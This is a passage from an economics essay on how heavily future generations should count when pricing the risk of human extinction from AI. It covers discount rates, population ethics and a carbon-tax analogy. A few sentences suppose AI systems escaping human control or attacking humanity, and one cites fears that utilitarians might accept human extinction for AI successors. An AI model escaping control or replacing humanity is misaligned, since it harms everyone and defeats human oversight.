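The formula r = ρ + θ × g, which splits the discount rate into impatience and growth, is known as the Ramsey rule, after the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey. It follows from diminishing marginal utility. For someone who consumes c, the utility of an extra dollar is proportional to c^(−θ). If consumption grows at a rate g, it reaches e^(gt) times today's level after t years, and an extra dollar then brings only e^(−θgt) times as much utility as it does now. Pure time preference reduces that by a further e^(−ρt). Multiplying the two gives

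e^(−ρt) × e^(−θgt) = e^(−(ρ + θg)t)

which is the same as discounting at ρ + θg a year.

The Ramsey rule gives a discount rate for dollars, but people will also pay more for safety as they get richer. If the VSL grows at rate k, preventing a death t years from now is worth e^(kt) times as many dollars as preventing one today, or e^(−(r − k)t) times as many after discounting at rate r. The right discount rate for lives is therefore r − k. At the 1.1% yearly growth that HHS assumes, a 3% rate for dollars becomes 1.9% for lives, and the future share rises from 30% to 47%.

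If the VSL grows as fast as the discount rate or faster, each later generation counts for at least as much as the one before, and the sum has no limit. Writing η for the income elasticity of the VSL, k is η × g, and the discount rate for lives becomes

r − k = ρ + (θ − η) × g

With ρ at 1%, the future shares are:

| θ | η | Rate for lives at 1.5% growth | Future share | Rate for lives at 10% growth | Future share |
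|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.5% | 37% | 11% | 1% |
| 2 | 2 | 1% | 67% | 1% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | −0.5% | sum has no limit | −9% | sum has no limit |

If AI brought growth of 10% a year, future generations could account for 1% of the total or practically all of it, depending on θ and the income elasticity of the VSL, which economists have estimated only for ordinary growth. The first row matches common practice. The second is closer to the basic model of the VSL, in which a θ of 2 implies an elasticity of at least 2. When θ and the elasticity are equal, the growth terms cancel, leaving only pure time preference, ρ. If ρ is also set to zero, the only remaining reason to discount future lives is the chance that they will never exist.

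### The rates governments use

Counting future generations would change the figure little for an American agency that follows the rules now in force. The reinstated 2003 edition of Circular A-4 uses discount rates of 3% and 7%, although it also lets agencies try a lower rate when a rule affects later generations. At 3%, counting future generations multiplies the figure by 1.4, which is less than the threefold gap between the low and high values that HHS gives for a statistical life.

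The 2023 revision's central discount rate of 2% would have given the future more weight. The revision also dropped the 7% rate, which, *Circular A-4* (2025), a journal article on the change, explains, was an estimate of the return on capital. Agencies were instead to use a "shadow price of capital", which counts a dollar taken from investment as costing more than a dollar taken from consumption. This accounts for lost investment without making the distant future almost worthless.

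The revision also let the discount rate decline over time. OMB's *Circular A-4 Appendix* (2023) keeps the rate at 2% until 2079 and then lowers it in steps to 1.1% for 2164 to 2172. On that schedule, a benefit of $1 million in 2172 is worth about $83,000 in 2026. It would be worth $54,000 at a constant 2%, $13,000 at 3% and $36 at 7%.

Weitzman argued that uncertainty about the right discount rate is a reason to use lower rates for the more distant future. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. A dollar a century from now is worth 37 cents today at 1% and less than a cent at 5%, for an average of 19 cents. A constant rate of 1.7% would give the same value, although the average of the two rates is 3%. For a dollar 300 years away, the equivalent constant rate is only 1.2%. It falls toward 1% because the 5% case adds almost nothing to the average over long periods. OMB applied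 the same reasoning by simulating 100,000 possible paths for the discount rate and averaging the discount factors. *The discount rate is not zero*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a "widespread consensus" that something like Weitzman's conclusion is correct, although economists disagree about the reasons and the exact conditions.

Britain's Treasury adopted declining rates in 2003, starting at 3.5% and falling in steps to 1% after 300 years. In the simple model, the decline raises the future share from 25% to 31%. The American schedule raises it from 45% to 51%, if its final rate of 1.1% continues for ever. Both increases are modest because discounting over the first few decades already removes most of the value.

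Agencies applied the American schedule to proposed rules for less than a year. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that OMB withdrew it in February 2025 to comply with the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025).

### Estimates of the future population

The population need not stay constant, and some estimates of how many people could live in the future are enormous. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to have about 10^13 stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros). If each star supported 10 billion people, 10^23 people could live at once. If people built computers around the stars to run simulated minds, he estimates that 10^38 minds could exist at once, assuming each star's computers performed 10^42 operations a second and each mind needed 10^17.

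Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, estimates how much life the future could hold. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years would amount to 10^16 lives of normal length. Settling the reachable universe would allow at least 10^34 years of biological human life, or 10^54 years for simulated minds. The Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill start with 10 billion lives a century on Earth for a million years. Their larger estimates assume 10^19 lives a century in the solar system for 10 billion years, and 10^25 a century in the Milky Way for 10 trillion years. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, compares these figures and argues that they greatly exaggerate what is at stake.

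At $10 million a life, without discounting and with 100 years to a life, they convert as follows:

| People counted | Lives | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Americans alive today | 3.4 × 10^8 | 3.4 × 10^15 |
| Everyone alive today | 8.2 × 10^9 | 8.2 × 10^16 |
| Everyone yet to be born, if birth rates stay low | 3 × 10^10 | 3 × 10^17 |
| Earth for a million years (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10^14 | 10^21 |
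| Earth for a billion years (Bostrom, 2013) | 10^16 | 10^23 |
| Virgo Supercluster for one century, biological people (Bostrom, 2003) | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Solar system (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10^27 | 10^34 |
| Reachable universe, biological people (Bostrom, 2013) | 10^32 | 10^39 |
| Milky Way (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10^36 | 10^43 |
| Virgo Supercluster for one century, simulated minds (Bostrom, 2003) | 10^38 | 10^45 |
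| Reachable universe, simulated minds (Bostrom, 2013) | 10^52 | 10^59 |

The third row comes from a projection by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, which Thorstad reports. If the world's birth rate settles at 1.66 children per woman, the population will shrink until hardly anyone is born, and at most 20 to 30 billion people will live after us. Even a rate of 1.8 gives only about 30 billion.

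Most of the other estimates measure how many people a place could support, which is a poor guide to how many will live there. The Earth could already feed a growing population, yet people in most rich countries have too few children to replace themselves. I also would not rely on a birth rate staying at 1.66 for a thousand years. Neither approach helps much in predicting the number of simulated minds, which would not depend on parents.

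A shrinking population also weakens Parfit's comparison, which assumes that the survivors of a catastrophe would rebuild. If survivors had no more children than people do now, a war or famine that killed a large part of humanity would permanently reduce the number of future lives. Thorstad, citing Alexandrie and Eden, writes that the number of lives lost to such catastrophes could be within a factor of 10 to 100 of the number lost to extinction.

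### Extinction risk as a discount rate

Future generations will exist only if humanity survives long enough. With a constant yearly extinction risk h, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−ht), which has the same form as discounting. An analyst who counts all lives equally should therefore still discount later ones at a rate of h. The expected length of the future is at most 1/h years, however long the Earth stays habitable. At a risk of 0.1% a year, humanity lasts 1,000 years on average, and the future is worth about 25 times the present generation's stake instead of 25,000 times.

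If natural dangers were the only threat, humanity could last a very long time. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, conclude from the 200,000 years or more that *Homo sapiens* has survived that the natural risk of extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. The longer record of the genus *Homo* suggests a risk below 1 in 870,000 a year. But having survived volcanoes and asteroids is not evidence about the risk from engineered diseases or AI.

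Thorstad recalculates the population estimates with a constant risk in every century. For 10 billion lives a century on Earth, the 10^14 lives over a million years fall to:

| Extinction risk per century | Expected future lives | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10^13 | 10^20 |
| 1% | 10^12 | 10^19 |
| 20% | 4 × 10^10 | 4 × 10^17 |

The last row is only about five times the value of everyone alive today. For the Milky Way, Thorstad still gets 10^27 lives at a risk of 1% a century, because he assumes they are spread evenly over time. That is generous, since most of these people would live after settlers had crossed the galaxy. Crossing it at a tenth of the speed of light takes about a million years, and the chance of surviving that long at 1% a century is about 2 in 10^44. But people spread across many stars would be much harder to wipe out, so a constant risk is least plausible in this case.

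A constant risk per century also limits the value of acting now. Bostrom calculated that lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives, since 10^−8 × 10^16 future lives = 10^8. Thorstad objects that this assumes humanity will last a billion years after one reduction in risk, when it must survive every later century too. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to be below about 2 in a million per century.

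People today can mostly affect only the risk in their own century. Let v be the value of one century of human life and q the risk in each century. If nobody acts, the expected value of the future is v × (1 − q)/q. Removing all of this century's risk raises it to v/q. The difference is

v/q − v × (1 − q)/q = v

Eliminating this century's risk is therefore worth exactly one century of life, whether the risk is 1% or 20%, because a higher risk makes the reduction larger but the expected future shorter. With 8.2 billion people and each life-year valued at $250,000 ($10 million per life divided by 40 years), a century is worth $205 quadrillion, only two and a half times the value of everyone now alive.

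Eliminating this century's risk is worth much more if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one, eliminating this century's risk is worth 2,000 centuries of life. The large figures for future generations therefore depend on both a large risk now and humanity becoming very safe after AI arrives. One contributor to the discussion of *The discount rate is not zero* doubts that humanity will become that safe, and thinks attacks by badly behaved AI systems could keep the risk at 1% to 5% a century even if a well-behaved one exists. At that level of risk, humanity would last about 2,000 to 10,000 years on average.

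Nobody knows the long-run risk, and uncertainty about it works like uncertainty about discount rates. If there is a 90% chance that the risk is 1% a year and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100,000, the expected future is about 10,000 years, nearly all of it from the lower risk. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2022) finds that such uncertainty strengthens the case for longtermism, the view that effects on the long-run future should weigh heavily in present choices. But it also makes that case depend on small probabilities of enormous benefits, and some people reasonably refuse to stake much on those.

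### The cost of a future life-year

Totals this large make almost any reduction in extinction risk look cheap. In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, Matheny (2007) considered a $20 billion system to find and deflect asteroids that would halve a one-in-a-million chance of extinction this century. He assumed that humanity would otherwise survive for another 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* did, with a population of 10 billion. That future contains 1.6 × 10^16 life-years. The system would save 8 billion of them on average, at a cost of $2.50 each.

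If only people now alive are counted, the same asteroid system costs about $120,000 per life-year. That is still well below the $346,000 implied by HHS's VSL without discounting, so the system passes an American cost-benefit test. With a background extinction risk of 1% a century, humanity would last about 10,000 years on average, and counting future generations would lower the cost to about $400 per life-year.

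Newberry's *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth Objects* builds on Matheny's work. Greaves and MacAskill later estimated that early efforts to detect asteroids cost 14 cents per life saved, with most of those lives in the far future.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) makes a similar calculation for $250 billion of spending that cuts the risk of extinction from biological disasters by 1%. Across three estimates of that risk, the cost per life-year ranges from 12 cents to $1,600. In the third model, which puts the risk at 0.005% to 0.014% a century, the cost is $18 to $50. Thorstad recalculates this figure for spending that lowers the biological risk only in this century. The cost rises to $1,800 to $5,000 if the total extinction risk is 1% a century, and to $35,000 to $100,000 if it is 20%. The spending would still pass a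 cost-benefit test at American values for a life-year, but it would be much less cost-effective than malaria prevention, which Thorstad puts at about $100 per life-year.

*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* counts only the 7.6 billion people alive when it appeared, each with 32.5 years left to live. It assumes a 1% chance of extinction spread over the century and estimates that reducing this risk costs $1,500 to $26,000 per life-year saved. In these examples, counting future generations mostly changes how safety spending compares with the most cost-effective charities, not whether it passes an ordinary government cost-effectiveness test.

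### Why the budget grows less than the damage

A damage figure 25,000 times as large does not justify a budget 25,000 times as large. Suppose x dollars of spending leaves a fraction e^(−αx) of the removable risk R, and extinction would cost D. The last dollar should prevent exactly one dollar of expected damage:

α × R × D × e^(−αx) = 1, so x = ln(α × R × D) ÷ α

The best budget rises with the logarithm of the damage. For illustration, let R be 1% and let every $100 billion halve the removable risk that is left:

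| People counted | Damage | Best total budget |
|---|---|---|
| Americans alive today | $3.4 quadrillion | $0.79 trillion |
| Later Americans too, discounted at 0.1% | $87 quadrillion | $1.3 trillion |
| Later Americans too, undiscounted for a million years | $85 quintillion | $2.2 trillion |
| Simulated minds in the reachable universe | $10^59 | $15 trillion |

Each tenfold increase in the damage adds about $330 billion to the justified spending, enough to cut the remaining risk to a tenth. The largest figure in the table is about 3 × 10^43 times the smallest, but it justifies only 19 times as much spending. In practice the budget would rise even less, because each extra dollar given up hurts more than the last. When Jones counts one future generation, the damage at least triples, but his budget only nearly doubles.

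The logarithmic result depends on how quickly returns to spending diminish. Under Jones's simple rule, if effectiveness stayed the same at every level of spending, the budget would grow almost in proportion to the damage. Multiplying the rule's $340 billion by 25,000 gives $8.5 quadrillion, about 270 years of American output, so spending would be limited only by how much people could give up and still live. No one has enough evidence to tell which of these two curves fits AI safety.

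RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) gives an example of setting the budget by the size of the damage alone. With every present and future life valued at $50,000, extinction costs $150 quintillion, and the journalist Bryan Walsh concluded that spending up to $750 trillion a year to prevent an asteroid strike would make economic sense. That was more than nine times the world's annual economic output. Spending that much would be worthwhile only if it removed the whole risk and no cheaper option could do the same. Matheny thought ordinary values for a statistical life would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence even if humanity had only a generation left.

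Counting future generations makes much smaller reductions in risk worth paying for. If lives over the next million years count without discounting, a $100 billion programme breaks even by lowering the probability of extinction by 1 in 850 million, compared with 1 in 34,000 if only Americans alive today count. But with a change that small, an analyst could hardly tell whether the programme would lower the risk or raise it, for example by giving developers false confidence.

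The discount rate more directly affects how long it is worth waiting for safer technology, because waiting has no fixed budget. At a discount rate of r, delaying all of a good future by one year loses a share r of its value. If humanity is otherwise likely to survive, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of about 0.01/r years. That is four months at a discount rate of 3%, a year at 1% and ten years at 0.1%. In 2003, Bostrom, who did not discount and expected galaxies to last for billions of years, put the delay at more than 10 million years.

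## Whether people who would never be born should count

Counting future generations can raise the cost of extinction from quadrillions of dollars to quintillions. The case for counting them rests on four claims:

1. On the whole, future lives would be good.
2. Other things equal, more good lives make the world better.
3. A life is worth the same whenever it takes place.
4. People today can affect whether those lives take place.

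Anyone who accepts all four should add the value of every expected future life to the cost of extinction.

The claim that future lives would be good is a prediction. Technology could make people much happier than they are now, but it could also make oppression permanent. If there is a 70% chance that future lives are good and a 30% chance that they are equally bad, their expected value is 40% of what it would be if they were sure to be good. Shulman and Thornley note that some longtermists care more about preventing future suffering than about making sure future people exist.

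Most of the ethical dispute is about whether adding good lives makes the world better. Few people think a couple who decide against a third child have done anything bad, even if the child would have been happy. If their decision harms nobody, it is unclear why it should be an enormous loss if billions of people are never born.

### Parfit's comparison

Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone helps to separate the value of future lives from the value of present ones. With 8.2 billion people alive, the first war would kill about 8.1 billion, and the second would kill only 82 million more. Someone who agrees with Parfit that the difference between the two wars is greater than the difference between peace and the first war must value humanity's future more than 8 billion present lives.

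Parfit expected most people to disagree, and they do. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a similar comparison to 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States, with a smaller disaster that killed 80% of people instead of 99%. Each participant saw one of five versions. Among those who ranked extinction worst and no disaster best, these shares agreed with Parfit that the last step was the bigger one:

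| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster kills people, no further prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Disaster kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Disaster leaves people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| Promise of a very long and nearly perfect future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long-term consequences. The reminder supports this conclusion because it doubled the share of participants who agreed with Parfit, even though it included no promise of a good future. The promise of a perfect future is weaker evidence for counting future lives, because participants who expect an ordinary future could reasonably answer differently without that promise.

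The majority's answer to the plain question is also easy to defend. In a simple model with a steady population, an analyst who discounts future lives at any rate above about 2.5% would agree with the majority. When the researchers asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.5 on a seven-point scale, slightly above neutral.

### How the main views change the figure

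Suppose that 100 billion people have lived so far, including everyone now alive, and that another 100 billion would follow over the next thousand years or so. All past and present lives are equally good, and the 8.2 billion people now alive are halfway through theirs. Extinction today would then cost living people the equivalent of 4.1 billion full lives. The American part of that loss is $3.4 quadrillion at the standard price. Scaling everything else in proportion, without discounting, gives these results:

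| View | Future lives compared with past ones | American loss from extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Equally good | $86 quadrillion |
| Average | Equally good | $3.4 quadrillion |
| Average | Twice as good | $45 quadrillion |
| Average | Half as good | A gain of $17 quadrillion |
| Critical level at half a typical life | Equally good | $45 quadrillion |
| Critical level 10% above a typical life | Equally good | A gain of $5 quadrillion |
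| Person-affecting | Any | $3.4 quadrillion |

On the total view, the best world is the one with the largest sum of well-being, so creating a happy person does about as much good as saving two 40-year-olds who each have half a life left. Parfit pointed out that the view also implies that, however happy a population is, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. He called this the repugnant conclusion.

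The average view avoids this by ranking worlds according to the average well-being of everyone who ever lives. If future people would be exactly as well off as past people, extinction would leave the average unchanged. If they would be twice as well off, extinction would prevent them from raising the average by half. If they would be half as well off, extinction would count as an improvement because it would keep the average from falling, even though all those people would have been glad to be alive. The answer also depends on how good life was for people long dead, and Parfit objected that nobody should have to study ancient Egypt to decide whether to have a child.

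A critical-level view gives a new life value only to the extent that its well-being exceeds some threshold. If the threshold is half the well-being of a typical life, each future life counts for half, but if it is slightly above that of a typical life, adding an ordinary happy person makes the world worse. Nobody knows how to measure the right threshold, yet moving it from zero to just above a typical life changes the result from a loss of $86 quadrillion to a gain of $5 quadrillion.

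According to person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. On these views, extinction does not harm people who never exist, so the dollar value of the catastrophe stays at $3.4 quadrillion. Thorstad notes that this kind of neutrality can defeat arguments based on even astronomical numbers of future lives, whereas most other objections only reduce those numbers.

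Neutrality also has problems. If having no child is exactly as good as having a child with a decent life, and exactly as good as having one with a wonderful life, then the decent life and the wonderful life must be equally good, which is plainly false. A defender can reply that having the child and not having the child are impossible to compare, rather than equally good. That position is coherent, but it means an analyst can't assign any value to the missing lives, including zero.

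Major policies change who meets whom, and so which children people have. If a government's policy ruins the climate of 2200, the people living then may owe their existence to that policy, and on a strict person-affecting view it has not harmed them. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Most people take it as a reason to care about future people's welfare, whoever they turn out to be, which is a weaker claim than that we have a reason to create more people.

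An analyst who can't decide between these views might take a weighted average of their estimates. Giving the total view a weight of 10% and the person-affecting view 90% produces a loss of about $12 quadrillion. But if the total view implies a loss of $85 quintillion, as it does for a million years without discounting, even a 1% weight adds $850 quadrillion. The view with the biggest numbers then determines the result almost regardless of how plausible it is. Tarsney describes this effect and notes that philosophers disagree about whether to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts.

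### A price for someone who may never exist

Someone who never exists makes no trade-off between money and safety, so there is no VSL to measure. Multiplying $10 million by 10^16 future lives therefore does not give a sum that anyone would pay or accept.

If a catastrophe happens in 2080, the objection applies only to people who would have been born afterward. Someone born in 2050 who dies in the catastrophe would have had an income and a wish to go on living, so an analyst can estimate their VSL in the usual way.

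Economists can still put a dollar value on those lives using a measure of social welfare. They assign some utility to a year of life, whoever lives it, and divide by the utility of an extra dollar today. The arithmetic is sound, but the result is an ethical judgment expressed in dollars. A finance ministry can defend the value it places on lives saved by road barriers with evidence of what people pay for their own safety, but it has no such evidence for the value of an additional person.

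It is also unclear whether $10 million is the right price on this approach. It covers the 40 years that an average adult has left, and at the same $250,000 a year, a full life of 80 years would be worth $20 million. But each year might deserve a lower price because, unlike a living person who dies, someone who never exists loses no plans or relationships.

### Pure time preference

People who accept that future lives count may still apply pure time preference, which gives less weight to welfare simply because it comes later. At a rate of 1% a year, the value of an unlimited future falls to about twice that of present lives.

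Ramsey thought it indefensible to value welfare less because it comes later. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one death today outweighs 22,000 deaths a thousand years from now. A government burying nuclear waste would then be justified in saving one life today by choosing a cheaper container that would kill 20,000 people in 3026.

The usual defence of discounting the future is that people are impatient, and a democratic government should respect what its citizens want. Shulman and Thornley report that impatience is part of the official rationale for American discount rates. But when a generation discounts its successors, other people bear the consequences, unlike when someone spends their own savings early.

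A better defence appeals to partiality. Most people care more about their grandchildren than about strangers in the distant future, just as they care more about their families than about strangers now. This supports giving the next few generations some extra weight, but not a constant discount rate. Hardly anyone feels closer to people living 5,000 years from now than to those living 5,100 years from now, yet at 1% a year the earlier group counts 2.7 times as much.

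Some economists also defend pure time preference because, without it, people today might have to give up most of their income for future generations. That is a good reason to limit what a generation must sacrifice, but a government can set such a limit directly, without treating later lives as less important.

### Contractualism

All the views above allow an analyst to add up small benefits to many people. Curran argues in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that contractualists cannot do this. In the version of contractualism Curran examines, an act is right if it is permitted by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object only to what happens to them, and their objections cannot be added together. One person's death therefore outweighs headaches for any number of other people.

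Curran's main example has 100 million people who each face a 0.005% risk of a fatal disease, and one man, Arthur, who already has it. There is enough money to protect the whole group or to cure Arthur, but not both. Protecting the group would save 5,000 lives on average, but it would improve each member's chance of survival only slightly, while Arthur will die without the cure. A contractualist who compares people's prospects one by one must save Arthur.

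A contractualist might instead look at outcomes and point to the roughly 5,000 people who will die. Curran replies that this fails when everyone shares a single risk, as with an asteroid or an AI that escapes control. Either all 100 million die or none do, so there is no group of 5,000 victims whose deaths the treatment can be expected to prevent. Each person still has only a heavily discounted complaint.

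The argument assumes a fixed future population, and Curran leaves aside people who might never be born. It also applies to people alive today. In another of Curran's examples, a volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing a city of 10 million, and the contractualist must treat one dying patient instead of making the volcano safe. Curran admits that this is hard to accept. One way to avoid this conclusion is to judge a whole programme of disaster prevention, which will very probably save somebody. That works for recurring disasters such as volcanoes and floods, but not for human extinction, which can happen only once.

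Curran's reasoning is less of a problem for a safety programme funded by ordinary taxpayers. Shulman and Thornley's package gives each American extra safety worth more than their share of the cost. If the alternative is a little more private spending for everyone, nobody has a strong complaint against the package. Someone does only when the money would otherwise save a person in Arthur's position.

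### Tiny probabilities and unpredictable effects

Even if every future life counts equally, those lives can justify spending today only if the spending changes the distant future. Tarsney compares using $1 million to produce 10,000 years of healthy life now with using it to raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years. He assumes that all of humanity's work over that period could raise the chance by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that work, so it would raise the chance by 2 in 100 trillion.

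If humanity settles the stars at a tenth of the speed of light, spending on survival does more good as long as the later risk of extinction is below about 1 in 7,400 a year. If humanity stays in the solar system at its present size, the risk must be below about 1 in 83 million a year. Thorstad objects that settlers would not move on at once, since a new planet has plenty of room. If they spend a thousand years filling each planet before travelling five light-years to the next, the risk must be below 1 in 69,000 a year even in the optimistic case.

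Thorstad's other objections, that humanity faces many risks and that its population may shrink, also lower the number of lives at stake. A common reply to the second is that groups with large families will eventually outnumber everyone else. Thorstad answers that birth rates are falling in those groups too, and that many of their descendants will not want large families. But a single group of 1 million that grew by 1% a year would pass 8 billion in about 900 years, so a forecast of 20 to 30 billion future lives holds only if no group keeps growing like this.

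Tarsney allows for such doubts by giving the optimistic assumptions low probabilities. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that people settle the stars and, if they do, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the yearly risk falls to one in a million. Spending on survival is then 47 times as good as the alternative. If there is also a one-in-a-million chance that the settlers fill space with simulated minds, it is about 160 billion times as good.

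Philosophers call it fanaticism to let scenarios this unlikely decide what to do. The problem is smaller for a government than for Tarsney's donor. The 2 in 100 trillion is so low partly because $1 million is a tiny share of humanity's resources and partly because Tarsney deliberately chose pessimistic numbers. If the money raised the chance of survival by 1 in 10 billion, and a civilization that never left the solar system eventually had a hundred times as much well-being as Earth has now, spending on survival would be the better choice at any yearly risk below 0.6%.

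Another doubt is that nobody can tell whether an action's distant effects will be good or bad, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. *The scope of longtermism* (Thorstad 2021) argues that most effects either fade or cancel out in expectation. Hiroshima and Nagasaki, for example, had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Rome's destruction of Carthage changed history, but it is still very hard to say whether for better or worse.

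Extinction is the clearest exception, because humanity cannot recover from it. Thorstad accepts that the long-term argument may have held for the American search for large asteroids, which cost $70 million. With 10^13 future lives, his lowest estimate, he puts the cost at $7 per life. That figure seems to omit his assumption that such an asteroid strikes only once in 6,000 centuries. Including it raises the cost to $42,000 per life, which is more than malaria prevention costs, although his larger population estimates still reduce it to almost nothing.

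The effects of AI safety work are harder to predict than those of a telescope, because safety research may also make AI more useful and speed up its development. But a programme that might raise the risk of extinction is also a poor use of money for people alive today. This uncertainty is a reason to doubt the programme, but no special reason to ignore future lives.

### What a democracy would pay

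Shulman and Thornley object on political grounds to counting all future lives at full value, saying the argument "overshoots". If preventing extinction is worth $85 quintillion, lowering its probability by one in a million is worth $85 trillion, nearly three years of American output. Counting only living Americans, it is worth $3.4 billion. A government that used the larger figure might build sealed underground colonies, pay scientists around the world to stop working on risky technologies, and cut pensions and medical care to cover the cost, so voters would soon remove it.

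They also argue that an ordinary cost-benefit test would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because the most effective measures already pass it and each further measure achieves less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease escapes and a 10% chance that an escape leads to an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the chance of escape, and early detection would halve the chance of catastrophe after an escape. Either measure alone would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, but adding the other would remove only another 0.25.

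Fast-falling returns weaken the claim about extreme sacrifice, because they also limit the budget of a government that counts every future life. Both claims can hold only if there are many expensive measures that each reduce the risk slightly, which is plausible for things like underground colonies.

Shulman and Thornley propose counting altruistic willingness to pay, the amount that living people would pay for the good of others, instead of giving future lives full value. They follow the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argue that people lose something when others disregard their moral commitments, and that governments should count the loss. The US Justice Department has already done this, counting what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term future,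 the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilization.

The $5 is an illustration, and it would add very little to the cost of extinction. If Americans each paid $5 a year for ten years to lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, they would in effect be valuing future generations at $16.5 trillion, about half a percent of the value of present American lives. They would each have to pay about $1,000 a year to double the total cost of extinction.

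No one has measured the true amount, and the available surveys are hard to interpret. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked Americans what share of the world's income should go to reducing the risk of extinction. The median answer was 11%, which would be about $9,500 a year for an American with an average income. But participants did not have to pay anything, and many presumably wanted to protect their own lives. When Coleman and colleagues asked another group to rank eight public goals, preventing extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

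Toby Ord, whose risk estimates Shulman and Thornley use, argues that counting future people need not demand unlimited sacrifice. Believing that people everywhere have equal worth does not oblige a country to ruin itself for foreigners, and he sees no reason why believing the same of people at all times should be different. Many moral views limit what one group must give up for another. Ord's long-term target for spending on existential risk is perhaps 1% of world output. He also thinks people can have reasons to prevent extinction that don't depend on the number of future lives, such as a duty not to be the generation that breaks a chain of 10,000 generations. Growiec and Prettner similarly count the loss of human history and heritage as one reason extinction is worse than the sum of its deaths.

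Thornley granted that some longtermist arguments do not call for too much spending, but replied that they do not establish how much risk a programme must remove for each billion dollars it costs. He is right that a duty to past generations has no obvious dollar value, but a government does not need one if it sets its budget first. With a budget of 1% of output, for example, it would fund the most effective measures until the money ran out, and the value of future lives would affect only which measures it chose.

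### AI successors

If AI systems replaced humanity and had good lives, someone who holds the total view might think that little of the future's value had been lost. In the example above, a 50% chance that such successors would flourish as much as people would have lowers the American loss from $86 quadrillion to $45 quadrillion. The $3.4 quadrillion loss to living people stays the same. If the successors could be far more numerous or happier than people, someone who holds the total view might even favour replacement.

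In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. Utilitarians can answer that an AI that escapes human control may pursue goals that produce no happiness, and that nobody yet knows whether AI systems can feel anything. Many utilitarians are also among those most worried about extinction.

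The journalist Sigal Samuel uses the term "AI successionists" for people who think AI should inherit the world even if humanity dies out. Torres (2026) objects in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that the label hides a wider group who reject that idea but still want to replace biological humans with transformed versions of themselves.

The $10^59 estimate of the future's value is based on 10^52 lives of simulated minds, so anyone who accepts it already assumes that minds running on computers can count. To be consistent, they would need some other reason to exclude a particular AI, such as doubt that it would be conscious or happy.

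## The social cost of carbon as a template for a tax on AI risk

Carbon dioxide, like AI, can harm people everywhere, including people not yet born, and whoever causes the harm pays for almost none of it. Economists measure this harm with the social cost of carbon, the discounted damage in dollars from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. A government could set a corrective tax at that amount per tonne. The equivalent for AI would be the expected damage from one more unit of AI development.

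### How economists price a tonne of carbon

Economists begin by projecting population, income and emissions, often as far as 2300. A climate model turns the emissions into temperatures and sea levels, and damage functions turn those into losses, such as deaths from heat and smaller harvests. The economists then repeat the whole calculation with a small extra pulse of carbon dioxide in one year, and compare the two runs:

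social cost of carbon = present value of (damage with the pulse − damage without it) ÷ tonnes in the pulse

In its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), the EPA estimated that a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 does about $190 of damage at a discount rate of 2%, $120 at 2.5% and $340 at 1.5%. A tonne emitted later does more damage ($230 for one emitted in 2030, at 2%) because it adds to the warming of a hotter and richer world.

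The EPA averaged three sets of damage estimates, one of which came from the model of Rennert and colleagues (2022). *Comprehensive Evidence Implies a Higher Social Cost of CO2*, their paper, had estimated the cost at $185. Deaths from heat and cold make up $90 of that, or 49%, damage to farming $84, and energy use and rising seas the remaining $11. Rennert and colleagues ran their model thousands of times with different values for the uncertain inputs, and 90% of the results fell between $44 and $413.

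Bressler (2021), in *The Mortality Cost of Carbon*, measured the harm from carbon emissions in deaths instead of dollars. In the central estimate, every 4,434 tonnes emitted in 2020 cause one extra death by 2100. That is about what three and a half Americans emit in a lifetime. Valuing each death at $10 million, without discounting, gives a cost of about $2,250 a tonne, 12 times the EPA's figure. Discounting explains part of the gap, because most of the deaths come late in the century. Economists also usually place a lower value on deaths in poorer countries.

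### The measure's legal status

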